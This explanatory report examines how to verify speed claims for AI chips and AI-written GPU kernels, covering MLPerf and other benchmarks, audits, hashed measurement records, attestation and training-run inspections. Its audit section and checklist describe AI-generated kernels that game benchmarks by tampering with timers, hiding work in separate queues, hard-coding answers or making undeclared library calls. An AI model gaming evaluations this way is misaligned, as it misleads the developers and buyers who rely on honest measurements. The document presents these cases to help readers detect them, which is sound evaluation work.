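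The failure rates also depend heavily on a rule that Li and colleagues chose. They required programs in the two largest collections to do the main work without libraries, although the original instructions to the models contained no general ban on them. A company that just wants fast code may not mind a library call, but the rule is more relevant to a claim that AI wrote a better kernel than NVIDIA's engineers did.

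Human reviewers who accepted openly declared library calls were more lenient than the audit when they examined 120 candidates without seeing its verdicts. For the two largest collections, their judgements imply that 44.2% to 51.6% of the accepted candidates were faulty, compared with 56.1% to 70.8% under the audit. The audit caught about 96% of the candidates that the reviewers considered faulty, but they considered about a quarter of the candidates it failed to be sound. A failed audit is therefore a good reason to read the code, though the reader may still find the kernel acceptable.

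The audit found no timing violations, but this is weak evidence that there were none. It detected two programs that Li and colleagues had built to tamper with the timer, but missed one that hid work in a separate queue. *SOL-ExecBench* found a hundred submissions that hid work this way.

### The 132 published speedups

Li and colleagues could compare 132 of the kernels with a published speedup. Of these, 22 passed the audit and 110 did not:

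| Reason | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Forbidden library calls | 69 |
| Wrong output | 24 |
| Timing violation | 0 |
| Unresolved | 17 |

The median published speedup for the 132 was 1.28, and the median in the new measurements was 1.09. Li and colleagues warn that this comparison does not show the original claims were overstated, because the test conditions differed. For example, they used an A800 GPU and an older version of PyTorch, while Sakana had used an H100.

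The 22 kernels that passed, all from Sakana's collection, had a higher median speedup in the new measurements (1.51) than in the published ones (1.15). The overall drop therefore doesn't prove that the published speedups were exaggerated, since the same reasoning would imply that Sakana understated the speedups of these 22.

The 132 are also not a random sample. Li and colleagues had timing checks for 577 candidates but withheld the speedups for 394 of them because repeated timings of the trusted program varied too much.

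### What a strict audit costs

A strict audit leaves a developer with fewer kernels to use. Li and colleagues took 232 tasks with five candidates each and used each validator, and then the audit, to choose a kernel for every task where at least one candidate passed. The audit covered 26.7% of the tasks, compared with 40.1% to 90.5% for the validators. Human reviewers then judged whether the chosen kernels were "unsafe", a category that includes kernels with undeclared library calls. The table shows the audit and the validators with the lowest and highest coverage. The counts of unsafe kernels for the two validators are calculated from the published percentages.

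| Chosen by | Tasks covered | Unsafe kernels | Remaining kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelGYM | 210 | 73 | 137 |
| CUDA-Agent | 93 | 14 | 79 |
| KernelAudit | 62 | 1 or 2 | 60 or 61 |

Compared with CUDA-Agent, the audit avoided 12 or 13 unsafe kernels and gave up 18 or 19 others (one of the audit's choices had no human label). That trade is worthwhile if a wrong result could spoil an expensive training run, but not if an engineer will review every kernel anyway. A developer could also use a quick validator during the search and audit only the kernels it ends up selecting.

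Most of the lost coverage came from missing evidence. Of the 1,160 candidates, 789 were inconclusive and only 187 failed, so more complete testing could raise coverage without relaxing the rules. Speed was even harder to establish. Only 6 of the 232 tasks had a selected kernel with a reliable speedup above 1, partly because most of the selected kernels had no usable timing.

### An order of checks

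A reader who meets a speedup for AI-written code can start with the cheapest checks:

1. Find the baseline. If it is plain PyTorch, ask for a comparison with TF32 switched on or with the best existing library. For a whole system, ask for vLLM or something similar.
2. Compare the claim with the chip's physical limits. ReLU has to read every input and write every output, so a 374-fold speedup is possible only if the baseline uses less than 0.3% of the memory bandwidth.
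3. Look at the individual results. Ask for the median over all tasks, including failures, and check whether the largest speedups come from tasks already known to be flawed.
4. Read the code of the fastest kernels. Look for fixed answers, library calls and changes to the timer. If the developer hasn't released the code, treat the speedup as untested.
5. Run the kernel on new inputs, including negative, very large and very small numbers, and call it several times with different data. Run it before the trusted program, so that no correct answer is left in memory. Test other input sizes if the claim covers them.
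6. Time the kernel with a separate program that waits for all work on the GPU to finish, and compare it with the baseline from step 1.

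## Independent benchmarks and who runs them

Several organisations test many chips on the same tasks and publish the results, so buyers and reviewers don't have to rerun every speed claim themselves. The best established of these benchmarks is MLPerf, which belongs to MLCommons, a non-profit with more than 125 member organisations. MLCommons (2026) counts more than 90,000 results to date. SemiAnalysis maintains another public benchmark, InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX). Three newer ones are AA-AgentPerf from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, TEAS from the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, and aistack from imec.

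These benchmarks are independent in different ways. Committees choose MLPerf's tasks, but the companies that sell the machines usually run the tests. SemiAnalysis runs its own tests but has relied on NVIDIA for access to some of the hardware. The table compares three of the benchmarks on six questions.

| | MLPerf | InferenceX | TEAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the workload? | Groups of members, including chip makers | SemiAnalysis | University researchers |
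| Who runs the machine? | The submitter, often a seller | SemiAnalysis | The researchers |
| Who tunes the software? | The submitter | SemiAnalysis, starting from public recipes, with help from chip makers | The researchers |
| Who pays? | Submitters, for their own runs | SemiAnalysis, with some hardware access from vendors | ARIA, a British government research agency |
| Who reviews the result? | Other submitters, and sometimes an auditor | Anyone who reads the public logs | Independent reproduction is planned |
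| Can an outsider repeat it? | Yes, if the system is on sale | Yes, with the same chips | Yes, with the same chips |

### MLPerf's divisions and categories

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a target accuracy. MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model. MLPerf Endpoints, which began in 2026, measures a running service by sending it requests over a network.

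A speed result counts only if the system's answers are accurate enough. In many of the inference tests, a system must reach 99% of the reference model's accuracy, and some tests have a stricter version that requires 99.9%. If the reference model gets 80% of questions right, the system needs 79.2%, or 79.92% in the stricter version. Submitters may use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers as long as they still meet the accuracy requirement.

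MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page describes two divisions. In the closed division, everyone uses the same model, so that the results compare hardware and software. In the open division, submitters may retrain the model or use another one. An MLPerf organiser told The Next Platform that the closed division bans retraining because a big company could retrain a model to raise its accuracy, then give up the extra accuracy to run it faster at lower precision.

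A result in the open division may still follow the closed division's rules. AMD entered 4-bit results for its MI355X in the open division in 2025 and said they met every requirement for closed submissions. That may well be true, but readers have only AMD's word for it, because reviewers had no reason to check open results against the closed rules.

MLPerf also sorts results by whether people can get the system:

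- **Available:** The system has a price, at least one outside customer has received or rented it, and others can reasonably do the same. Its software must be available too.
- **Preview:** The system will soon be available. The submitter has to enter it again as an available system, usually within a round or two, and match the earlier speed. Otherwise MLPerf marks the preview result as invalid.
- **Research, development or internal:** This category covers prototypes and chips that a company keeps for itself.

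Anyone who submits a system in the "available" category must supply or identify all the software needed to repeat the result. In the other two categories, a submitter can keep a program private and give only its checksum, a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents.

### One submission from run to publication

Suppose a server maker wants to publish a closed-division result for Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, on a server with eight GPUs. Under the 2024 version of MLPerf's submission rules, it goes through these steps:

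1. At least eight weeks before the deadline, the company registers, signs a licence agreement for its code and starts attending meetings.
2. A week before the deadline, the organisers send out random seeds for the load generator, the program that sends requests to the server. Until then, nobody can prepare for a particular sequence of requests.
3. The company runs the test in two ways. In the offline scenario, the server has all the requests from the start, while in the server scenario they arrive over time and it must answer within a latency limit. MLCommons' *Submission Guidelines* set a minimum of ten minutes for each, plus further runs that test compliance with the rules.
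4. The company uploads its code, settings, system description and logs in encrypted form, and an automatic checker looks for errors. The deadline is a Friday at 1 pm Pacific time. Half an hour later, all submitters receive a summary of everyone's results.
5. In the first week of review, submitters read each other's code and file objections that cite the offending lines and the rule they break. Each must review at least one other submission.
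6. In the second week, the company responds to any objections and the review committee rules on them. If the committee can't agree, the submitters vote, with one vote per organisation.
7. In the third week, the company fixes its code. Wednesday is its last chance to withdraw some or all of its results.
8. MLCommons publishes all the results and code on the Wednesday of the fourth week, 26 days after the deadline.

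Engineers from rival companies are good reviewers because they know the tricks and want to find them, but they could go easy on a trick they use themselves. MLPerf's committee accepts this risk and operates on "balance of interests rather than by avoiding conflict of interest". Companies may vote on objections to their own submissions.

The balance depends on who takes part. In *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, NVIDIA's announcement of the November 2026 training results, Koparkar (2026) counts 20 partner organisations that submitted results on NVIDIA's platform. Each had a vote if the 2024 rules still applied. Many of these companies sell or rent out NVIDIA's chips, so they gain little from a ruling against NVIDIA. Some also sell AMD's chips, which should reduce this effect.

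The committee also keeps its review discussions and votes confidential, so the public doesn't learn which objections failed or which results a company withdrew. A company can look at its rivals' scores for 19 days before it decides whether to withdraw its own. The published results are therefore probably somewhat better than the submitted ones.

### Audits and corrections

Some submissions also go through an audit. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes the procedure. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and connects to the machine remotely, or directs the company's staff over a shared screen. The auditor compares the hardware and software with the submitted description, then picks some of the tests and reruns them. The results should be within about 2% of the published ones. An audit takes at least four hours and can last several days.

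One of the checks is for stored answers. The auditor asks the company to damage the model slightly, for example by removing one of its layers, and to run it again. A system that calculates its answers should now give bad ones at about the same speed. If the answers are still good, the system isn't calculating them. The company also has to show that its optimisations would work on other models.

An audit is much stronger evidence than a vendor's own report, although a remote auditor still depends on the company for access to the machine. Jiang writes that the audited system must be in the "available" category. Audits therefore leave out prototypes and in-house chips, which are the hardest systems for outsiders to test.

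Other submitters sometimes, in effect, rerun a vendor's tests. In the April 2026 round, nine partners entered results on AMD's chips, and NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that those results were within 4% of AMD's own. This is good evidence that AMD's results don't depend on one specially prepared machine, but weaker evidence about its software, because the partners probably used much the same code.

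After publication, any MLCommons member can challenge a result, but an outsider who finds a mistake in the published code has to persuade a member to raise it. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection, and if they take it up, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest. MLCommons keeps a public log of results it has changed or invalidated.

### Rankings in the 2026 results

In the September 2026 inference round, v6.1, AMD came first on DeepSeek R1, while NVIDIA's GB300 led on GPT-OSS 120B among both 8-GPU and 72-GPU systems, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). A buyer who looked only at DeepSeek R1 would have picked a different supplier from one who looked only at GPT-OSS 120B.

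AMD's win doesn't show that its chip is faster, because AMD used a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs, while NVIDIA's GB300 and GB200 entries had 288. AMD could have come first even if each of its chips did only 57% as much work as one of NVIDIA's.

Results also depend on the latency limit. In SemiAnalysis' July figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the B300 was clearly ahead of the B200 only at the faster of the two response speeds.

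MLPerf's official results cover whole systems, and vendors calculate per-chip figures themselves. In July, CoreWeave (2026), which rents out GPUs, advertised 6,496 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek R1. It labelled the figure unverified because it had divided the system's total by 68 GPUs. The division is easy to check. The system was handling 16,384 requests at once, so each user would have received about 27 tokens per second on average.

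The comparison between NVIDIA's Rubin and its predecessor, the GB300, shows how much the choice of test can matter:

| Test | Rubin's speed divided by the GB300's |
|---|---|
| MLPerf Training v6.1, per GPU | Up to 2 |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1, 72-GPU system | 1.95 |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3, per kilowatt | 11 |
| The same Endpoints runs, per GPU | 28 |

The last two ratios come from numbers Koparkar gives below a chart. Kimi K3 is a large open model, and in the test it does the work of an AI agent. Rubin produced 41,414 tokens per second using 32 GPUs and 101 kilowatts. The GB300 system produced 2,210 tokens per second using 48 GPUs and 60 kilowatts.

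Both systems had to give each user at least 50 tokens per second. To do so, the GB300 system handled only 48 requests at once, one per GPU, so it gained little from batching. Rubin handled 1,024, or 32 per GPU. Rubin's elevenfold lead matters to a company that needs that speed on this model. If slower responses were acceptable, the GB300 could use larger batches and the gap would probably be much smaller.

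The comparison also has three smaller problems. Endpoints counts only speeds that a submitter has measured, and the GB300 run delivered 56 tokens per second per user, so the system might have served more people at exactly 50. Rubin's users also waited longer for the first token, with the slowest tenth waiting at least 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds on the GB300. Finally, MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result.

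MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require advertisers to state differences in chip count and identify unverified results. Koparkar calls the Kimi result provisional, but the announcement's opening gives the tenfold gain without that qualifier.

### InferenceX and AA-AgentPerf

SemiAnalysis reruns its tests whenever the configuration changes, for example after a software release. It used to run them every night, but the number of combinations grew too large. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that each point on its charts links to a public log of the run, with the exact software versions and commands. Anyone with the same chips can run the same script. The results stay up, but the logs disappear after 90 days, so a reader who may need to check a claim later will need a saved copy of the log.

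In August 2026 SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test built from recorded sessions of coding agents. These agents read large amounts of code, call tools, wait for the results and sometimes start helper agents. Much of each request repeats the one before it, so a chip can save a lot of work by keeping earlier results in its cache. Older tests used unrelated prompts of a fixed length, so they did not measure this saving.

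AgentX replays the timing and length of each message in a session, but fills the messages with artificial text to protect users' privacy. It puts a unique marker at the start of each session so that a server that receives the same session twice can't reuse its old results and look faster than it is. A valid run lasts at least 15 minutes.

AgentX replays use artificial text that means nothing, and the model writes a fixed number of tokens even if it would normally have stopped earlier. Speculative decoding works better on predictable text, so its gains on AgentX may differ from those on real code. The replay also can't show whether the agent would have completed its task. SemiAnalysis checks the model's accuracy separately for each result.

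Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the dataset and keeps over 1,000 chips running for the full set of tests. Renting a thousand chips at the H100 price used earlier would cost about $13.6 million a year, and many of these chips are newer and more expensive. Few universities could afford a rival benchmark on this scale.

Artificial Analysis also replays coding sessions in its *AA-AgentPerf* benchmark. Requests are up to 131,000 tokens long and average about 27,000, while half of the answers are shorter than about 150 tokens. The main result is the number of agents a system can serve at once per megawatt, at a given speed. If each request in the Kimi K3 runs above counts as one agent, Rubin's 1,024 requests on 101 kilowatts come to about 10,100 agents per megawatt, and the GB300's 48 on 60 kilowatts come to 800.

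This measure is useful for a data centre that is short of electricity, but less useful for a company that rents a few GPUs by the hour and needs to know the cost per agent. Artificial Analysis accepts submissions and publishes results continuously.

### TEAS and aistack

TEAS is the only one of the five that a government agency funds. *TEAS Bench* (2026), from EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, announced it in September. It is designed to include less common chips, and covers accelerators from the smaller chip makers Tenstorrent and Cerebras as well as from NVIDIA and AMD. The researchers found that the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest, so they publish cost, accuracy and performance together and don't name a winner.

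TEAS also times the whole system. When an agent calls a tool, such as a program that runs tests on its code, the work moves to an ordinary CPU and the accelerator may be idle. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds, including 20 for tool calls. An accelerator twice as fast cuts the total to 40 seconds, so the user sees a speedup of only 1.5x.

The benchmark is still new, and EPCC plans to add measured energy use, more samples for each configuration and reproduction by independent groups. Until then, readers should be cautious about small differences between chips and about any energy figures.

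As part of aistack, imec promises to run models on chips that are not yet on sale. This would be useful because chip makers' own projections are often the only figures for such chips. But imec also promises results that buyers can reproduce, and they couldn't do that without the chip, so readers would have to trust imec until it came out.

imec says that it sells nothing and takes no sides, yet it offers the benchmark to chip makers as "a sales tool". The two are compatible if imec publishes bad results as readily as good ones. If a chip maker could keep a bad result private, the published ones would say little about the average chip.

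### Tuning for the test

Benchmarks give companies a reason to speed up only the test. In 2024 the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body that publishes tests for ordinary processors, ruled that an Intel compiler (a program that turns source code into machine instructions) included an optimisation based on advance knowledge of one test's code and data. The optimisation sped up that test but would have helped few other programs. SPEC stopped publishing results that used it and attached a notice to the existing ones, which numbered more than 2,600 according to press reports.

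It is encouraging that SPEC acted against one of the largest companies in its field, but buyers had been able to use the inflated results until then. Rerunning the test with the same compiler would have confirmed the published speed, because Intel's processors really had run it that fast, but it was a mistake to treat that speed as a guide to other programs.

This kind of tuning is often hard to tell from real progress. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page reports that new software alone made the GB300 up to 2.7 times faster between two inference rounds. If customers get the same software and it speeds up their own models, they benefit as much as NVIDIA does. A buyer can check whether the speedup carries over by running the new version on a model outside the benchmark.

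SemiAnalysis tries to avoid the problem by using the standard releases of vLLM and SGLang, another free program for serving models, and following their public instructions. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements that developers have made to public software using AgentX as a guide, and they expect most of these to help ordinary users too. That is plausible because the test resembles real use, but the improvements also mean that the industry is now tuning its software for AgentX.

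### Missing entries and old models

Companies choose which tests to enter. A chip that is fastest on two tests out of ten can have a perfect record if its maker skips the other eight. In the April 2026 inference round, AMD entered no result for DeepSeek R1, which Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* describes as the most advanced model in the set. AMD said it planned to enter one later, and in September it did and came first, with the 512 GPUs described above.

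Google submitted no TPU to that April round or to the one before it. Key Context reports that the round tested accelerators from AMD, NVIDIA and Intel, so Amazon's Trainium and Cerebras's chips were missing too. Google does take part in training tests, and Google (2026) published ten results in November, on its Ironwood TPUs and on NVIDIA's GPUs. When companies stay out of a round, a "record" is only the best result among those that entered. A chip's absence is weak evidence that it is slow, because a submission takes months of engineering work and a company may have better uses for its staff.

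Even the companies that take part can be hard to compare. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different system sizes, models and scenarios in April, and that each publicised the results that favoured it.

The workloads also become outdated. Under the 2024 rules, MLPerf's groups start planning a new test about seven months before submissions are due and choose the model about five months before. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, was still part of the September 2026 round. Old tests help track progress over the years, but engineers have had a long time to tune for them, and few buyers still want to run Llama 2 70B. MLCommons created Endpoints partly for this reason. Submitters can now enter results at any time, and MLCommons aims to support new models as soon as they come out.

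### Ties between testers and vendors

Chip makers help write the tests used to measure their own hardware. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) thanks staff of NVIDIA and Krai, a benchmarking company, for creating the text-to-video test, and staff of Dell and AMD for another. An NVIDIA engineer sits on the board of MLCommons, and AMD says it helped shape Endpoints. This is partly unavoidable, since few other people know how to write such tests. Involving several rivals offers some protection, but they share an interest in tests that make new hardware look worth buying.

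SemiAnalysis sells research about the companies whose chips it tests, and it needs their cooperation to get new hardware early. Engineers from AMD and NVIDIA contributed to AgentX, and NVIDIA maintains the program that generates the load. These ties don't seem to have made SemiAnalysis timid, since it harshly criticised AMD's software in 2024. The public code and logs also protect against bias, because AMD's engineers can read NVIDIA's program and would complain if it favoured NVIDIA's chips.

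Public logs offer less protection against bias in what SemiAnalysis chooses to test. A model or response speed that suits one company can dominate the charts even if every run is accurate. SemiAnalysis also lists OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, although the first results came from OpenAI's own laboratory. Readers can open the log behind a result to see who ran it.

### Whether private testing is enough

There is a good case that governments don't need to add another benchmark. The private ones test the most important chips on sale, publish their results for free and keep up with new software. Rivals check each other's work at their own expense, with more expertise than a public agency could easily hire. Buyers who spend billions on chips also have a strong incentive to fund good tests and to run their own before signing a contract. A government benchmark for the same chips and models would mostly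 duplicate this work, and might be slower because of public procurement.

This argument is convincing for popular models on chips that anyone can rent, but much weaker for chips that are not yet on sale. MLPerf accepts these chips in its preview category and rightly requires later confirmation of the results. But the confirmation may come half a year after the first result, when many customers have already ordered.

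In-house chips are a more lasting problem because there may never be an available version to test. OpenAI could enter Jalapeño in MLPerf's internal category, where rivals would review the code. But under the rules described above, OpenAI could keep some of the software private, and the chip would not qualify for an audit. OpenAI has no customers for the chip who might demand better evidence, yet investors, competitors and governments use such figures to judge how much computing the company can do.

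Small research groups get the least from the existing benchmarks. If a doctoral student publishes a kernel and claims it is 1.4 times faster than the best existing one, none of the five benchmarks will routinely test it, because they compare chips and widely used software. AgentX is free and the student can run it on a rented server, but nobody else will have confirmed the result. MLPerf is open to universities, and the University of Florida took part in the November training round. But a submitter has to attend meetings for weeks and review someone else's code, which is a lot of work for one kernel. Commercial testers have little reason to offer a cheaper service, because no buyer needs the result.

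## Evidence for readers who cannot use the hardware

A company that lets nobody else use its chip can still support its claims with tamper-evident measurements, results that readers can check on an ordinary computer, or a statement digitally signed by the chip. For training runs, researchers have proposed inspections, power meters and cryptographic proofs. Each kind of evidence supports part of a claim, and running times are among the hardest parts to verify.

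### Records that reveal later changes

Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, describe a way to publish benchmark results so that a reader can trace every number to the measurements behind it. The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The record has four layers:

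1. Each measurement is a small file with the task, the settings, the result, and the chip's clock speed, temperature and power during the run.
2. Each summary figure, such as a median, lists the hashes of the measurements behind it.
3. Each number in the paper points to the hash of a summary.
4. One final hash covers the whole collection.

Alpay and Başaran published an archive of 240 measurements, each with a hash. A reader can recalculate all the hashes and medians from the archive without a GPU or an internet connection. If someone edits a measurement after publication, its hash no longer matches the one in the summary, and the final hash doesn't match either.

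The hashes show only that nobody has changed the files since the final hash became public. The claimant could have edited a measurement before that, or left out the slow runs. Publishing a hash of the test plan, including the number of runs, before testing starts would make it harder to leave any out.

### Checking a matrix product without recalculating it

Suppose a company says its chip multiplied the matrices A and B and got C. A reader could repeat the multiplication, but a check published by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds in 1977 takes much less computation. The reader picks a random column of numbers, x, and compares A(Bx) with Cx. If C is the product of A and B, the two are equal.

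For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The company reports a matrix C that has 51 in place of 50. With x = (1, 2), Bx is (17, 23) and A(Bx) is (63, 143). But Cx is (63, 145), so the reader knows that C is wrong without calculating AB.

Each random column catches a wrong product at least half the time, so eight random columns together miss it at most once in 256 times.

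The check takes less arithmetic than the full product because it multiplies matrices by columns instead of by each other. For matrices with n rows and n columns, multiplying by one column takes about 2n² operations, and the check does this three times per column, for Bx, A(Bx) and Cx. With k random columns, the check takes 6kn² operations, while the full product takes 2n³, or n/(3k) times as many. For n = 8,192 and k = 8, the full product takes about 341 times as many operations as the check.

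Chips round their results, so A(Bx) and Cx differ slightly even when C is right. Alpay and Başaran call the relative difference the residual. They measured it for many correct products and set the tolerance at three times the largest value. In their example, a correct 16-bit product had a residual of 3.06 × 10⁻⁴, within the tolerance of 6.06 × 10⁻⁴. When they flipped one bit in the product, the residual rose to 2.01 × 10⁻³, more than three times the tolerance, and the check rejected the product.

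The same tolerance can expose a company that calculates at a lower precision than it says. An 8-bit product left a residual of 1.58 × 10⁻³ and failed the 16-bit test. But this works only for some formats. The check could not distinguish BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, from 8-bit numbers because both left almost the same residual. On an H200 GPU, a product could also be wrong by about 0.1% at 16 bits, or 0.5% at 8 bits, and stay within the tolerance.

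The claimant must not know x before fixing the product C. Alpay and Başaran used a known x to alter C by half its total size, and it still passed the check. They also altered all four copies identically, and comparing several chips then did not reveal the change. Their remedy is to calculate x from the hash of C, so that any change to C also changes x. With x calculated this way, the altered product left a residual of 0.636 and failed.

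### Silent hardware errors

The random check also guards against chips that produce wrong results without reporting an error. Alpay and Başaran cite studies of large data centres in which about one processor core in a thousand did this. A faulty chip can run at full speed, so a benchmark that measures only time would not detect the fault.

Repeating the run doesn't always reveal a fault, because some faults give the same wrong answer every time. Alpay and Başaran inserted such a fault into an attention calculation. The repeated runs agreed perfectly, but the residual (here, the difference from a more precise calculation) rose from 0.002 to 0.22.

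They also tried to provoke errors on an RTX 5090 by running it hot for 14 minutes with sudden swings in power. All 139,264 products they checked were correct. This result is weak evidence of how common faulty chips are, since they stressed only one card. If one card in a thousand is faulty, a test of a single card will miss the problem 99.9% of the time.

Large training runs give rare faults many more chances to occur. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives a rate of roughly one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 would have had between 27 and 266 silent errors.

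### What the record proves about speed

A record of this kind is good evidence that the outputs are right and the files unaltered, but weak evidence about speed. Alpay and Başaran report a median of 484 TFLOP/s for 8-bit matrix multiplication on an RTX PRO 6000, from 24 repetitions. A dishonest author could have halved every running time before calculating the hashes. The median would then be 968 TFLOP/s, but the hashes would still match and the products would still be correct. Alpay and Başaran write that a producer cannot fabricate a reported number, but that is true only of the outputs.

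A reader can't recover the speed from the record either. Two cards of the same model gave products that matched to the last bit, but their 16-bit speeds differed by 2.6%. Alpay and Başaran also used an H200 to try to recreate the record of a card they no longer had. They recovered all 20 of the missing card's residual levels but none of its eight speeds.

Readers therefore still have to trust the claimant's clock and the computer that recorded the times. Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that their method assumes nobody has tampered with that computer.

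With a live connection to the machine, a reader could time the work with their own clock instead of the company's. Suppose the reader sends a random starting number, and the company's chip has to do 10,000 multiplications of 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each starting from the previous result. This takes 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations. If hashes of all the results arrive 16 seconds later, the hardware sustained at least 687 TFLOP/s. The reader can then request a few of the products and check them with random columns. But the company could have split each multiplication between two chips, so the reader also needs evidence about the hardware.

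### Attestation by the chip

Attestation transfers some of this trust from the claimant to the chip maker. The maker builds a secret key into each chip and publishes what outsiders need to check its signatures. When the machine starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash. If this matches the hash of the published software, a reader learns that a genuine chip of a certain type started with exactly that software. On NVIDIA's GPUs, attestation is used with a confidential mode, in which the hardware encrypts data travelling to and from the GPU so that the machine's owner can't read or change it. The CPU needs similar protection and supplies its own signed report.

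A signed report identifies the hardware and software but doesn't include a speed measurement. A benchmark program inside the protected environment could time itself and have the hardware sign the result. The company would then have to break the protection to change the number. In the remote test above, attestation could also show that a single GPU did the work.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that in confidential mode, the usual GPU timer can return negative values and NVIDIA's profiler can't trace individual kernels. NVIDIA restricts both because precise timings can leak secrets. Asad and Grunseid instead used a counter on the GPU or the total elapsed time. These methods are enough to measure a whole model's throughput, but a claim about one short kernel is harder to support.

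Confidential mode also slows the system down, and three studies measured by how much. Two are from confidential computing companies, one by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai and the other, *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), from Phala. The third, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), is from ETH Zurich, a university.

| Study | GPU | Task | Speed lost |
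|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Serving a small Llama model | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, well configured | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Serving, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Matrix multiplication | 0.2% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Serving | 13–27% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. When one GPU serves a model, most of the slowdown comes from communication with the CPU, because each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sends 181 commands for each step of text generation. Confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long, but the step took only 4% longer when they bundled the commands into one. In training, the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

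An attested speed is therefore a speed in confidential mode, and the slowdown from that mode can be larger than the speedup someone wants to prove. A claimant could publish both the attested speed and the ordinary one. If they differ by 3%, readers have good reason to believe the ordinary figure, but if they differ by 35%, readers have to take much more of it on trust.

Attestation covers less of a large system than of a single chip. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs. The B300 protects those links, but Yin and Wang point out that the attestation leaves out the software that controls the switches between GPUs.

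Readers also have to trust whoever controls the signing keys. NVIDIA's signature is useful evidence about a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA's chips. A signature from OpenAI's Jalapeño would be much less useful if OpenAI controlled the keys, because readers would again be relying on OpenAI's word.

### Statements and invoices for training runs

The simplest evidence about a training run is a signed statement from the developer. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that the statement include the accelerator type, software versions, start and end times and a hash of the logs, and that the signature also cover a hash of the finished model. Readers can then check that the statement belongs to exactly this model and that nobody has changed it since it was signed, but they still don't know whether the statement is true.

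If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company can confirm the GPU-hours it billed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which developers report large runs in advance and cloud companies check these reports before providing the chips. But this doesn't help with developers that own their data centres.

The evidence a developer needs also depends on whether it might overstate or understate its compute. A developer that claims a large run has to show that the work took place, while one that wants to stay below a legal threshold has to show that it did no more than it declared. The second is harder to show because the evidence must cover all the developer's chips.

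### Shavit's inspection scheme

Most later proposals draw on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, who wanted governments to be able to check each other's large training runs as well as those of companies. The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, each chip's built-in software saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory and records the hash.
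2. The developer keeps a transcript of each run, with the training data, the settings and the model at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that explains each one.
4. The inspectors repeat short segments of the training, from one saved version of the model to the next, and compare the results. They accept small differences due to rounding.

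A true transcript shows how much computing the run took and what kind of training it was. The rules would require each run to start from random numbers that inspectors can regenerate, to stop a developer from presenting one long run as several short ones.

The number of inspections needed depends on how many chips a forbidden run would use. Suppose the world has 10 million chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP that lasts 30 days would need about 1,300 of them at full speed. Each has a 95% chance of saving at least one copy in that time. To have a 90% chance of finding one of these chips, inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. Shavit estimates that this would take about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

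Larger runs are easier to find because they use more chips. The table shows Shavit's figures for chips as fast as the H100:

| Size of run, FLOP | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (Google's PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because a copy made before a run reaches the limit can't show that the run exceeded it. The scheme would therefore be poor at catching a developer that exceeded the limit by 10%.

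Repeating part of the training is affordable. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours under the assumptions used earlier, so repeating 1% of it would cost about $140,000 at $2 an hour. If the transcript has 5,000 segments and a tenth of them are false, checking 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it is 1%. The developer would also have to pause the chips to save each copy of the model and store many copies, which can take up terabytes each.

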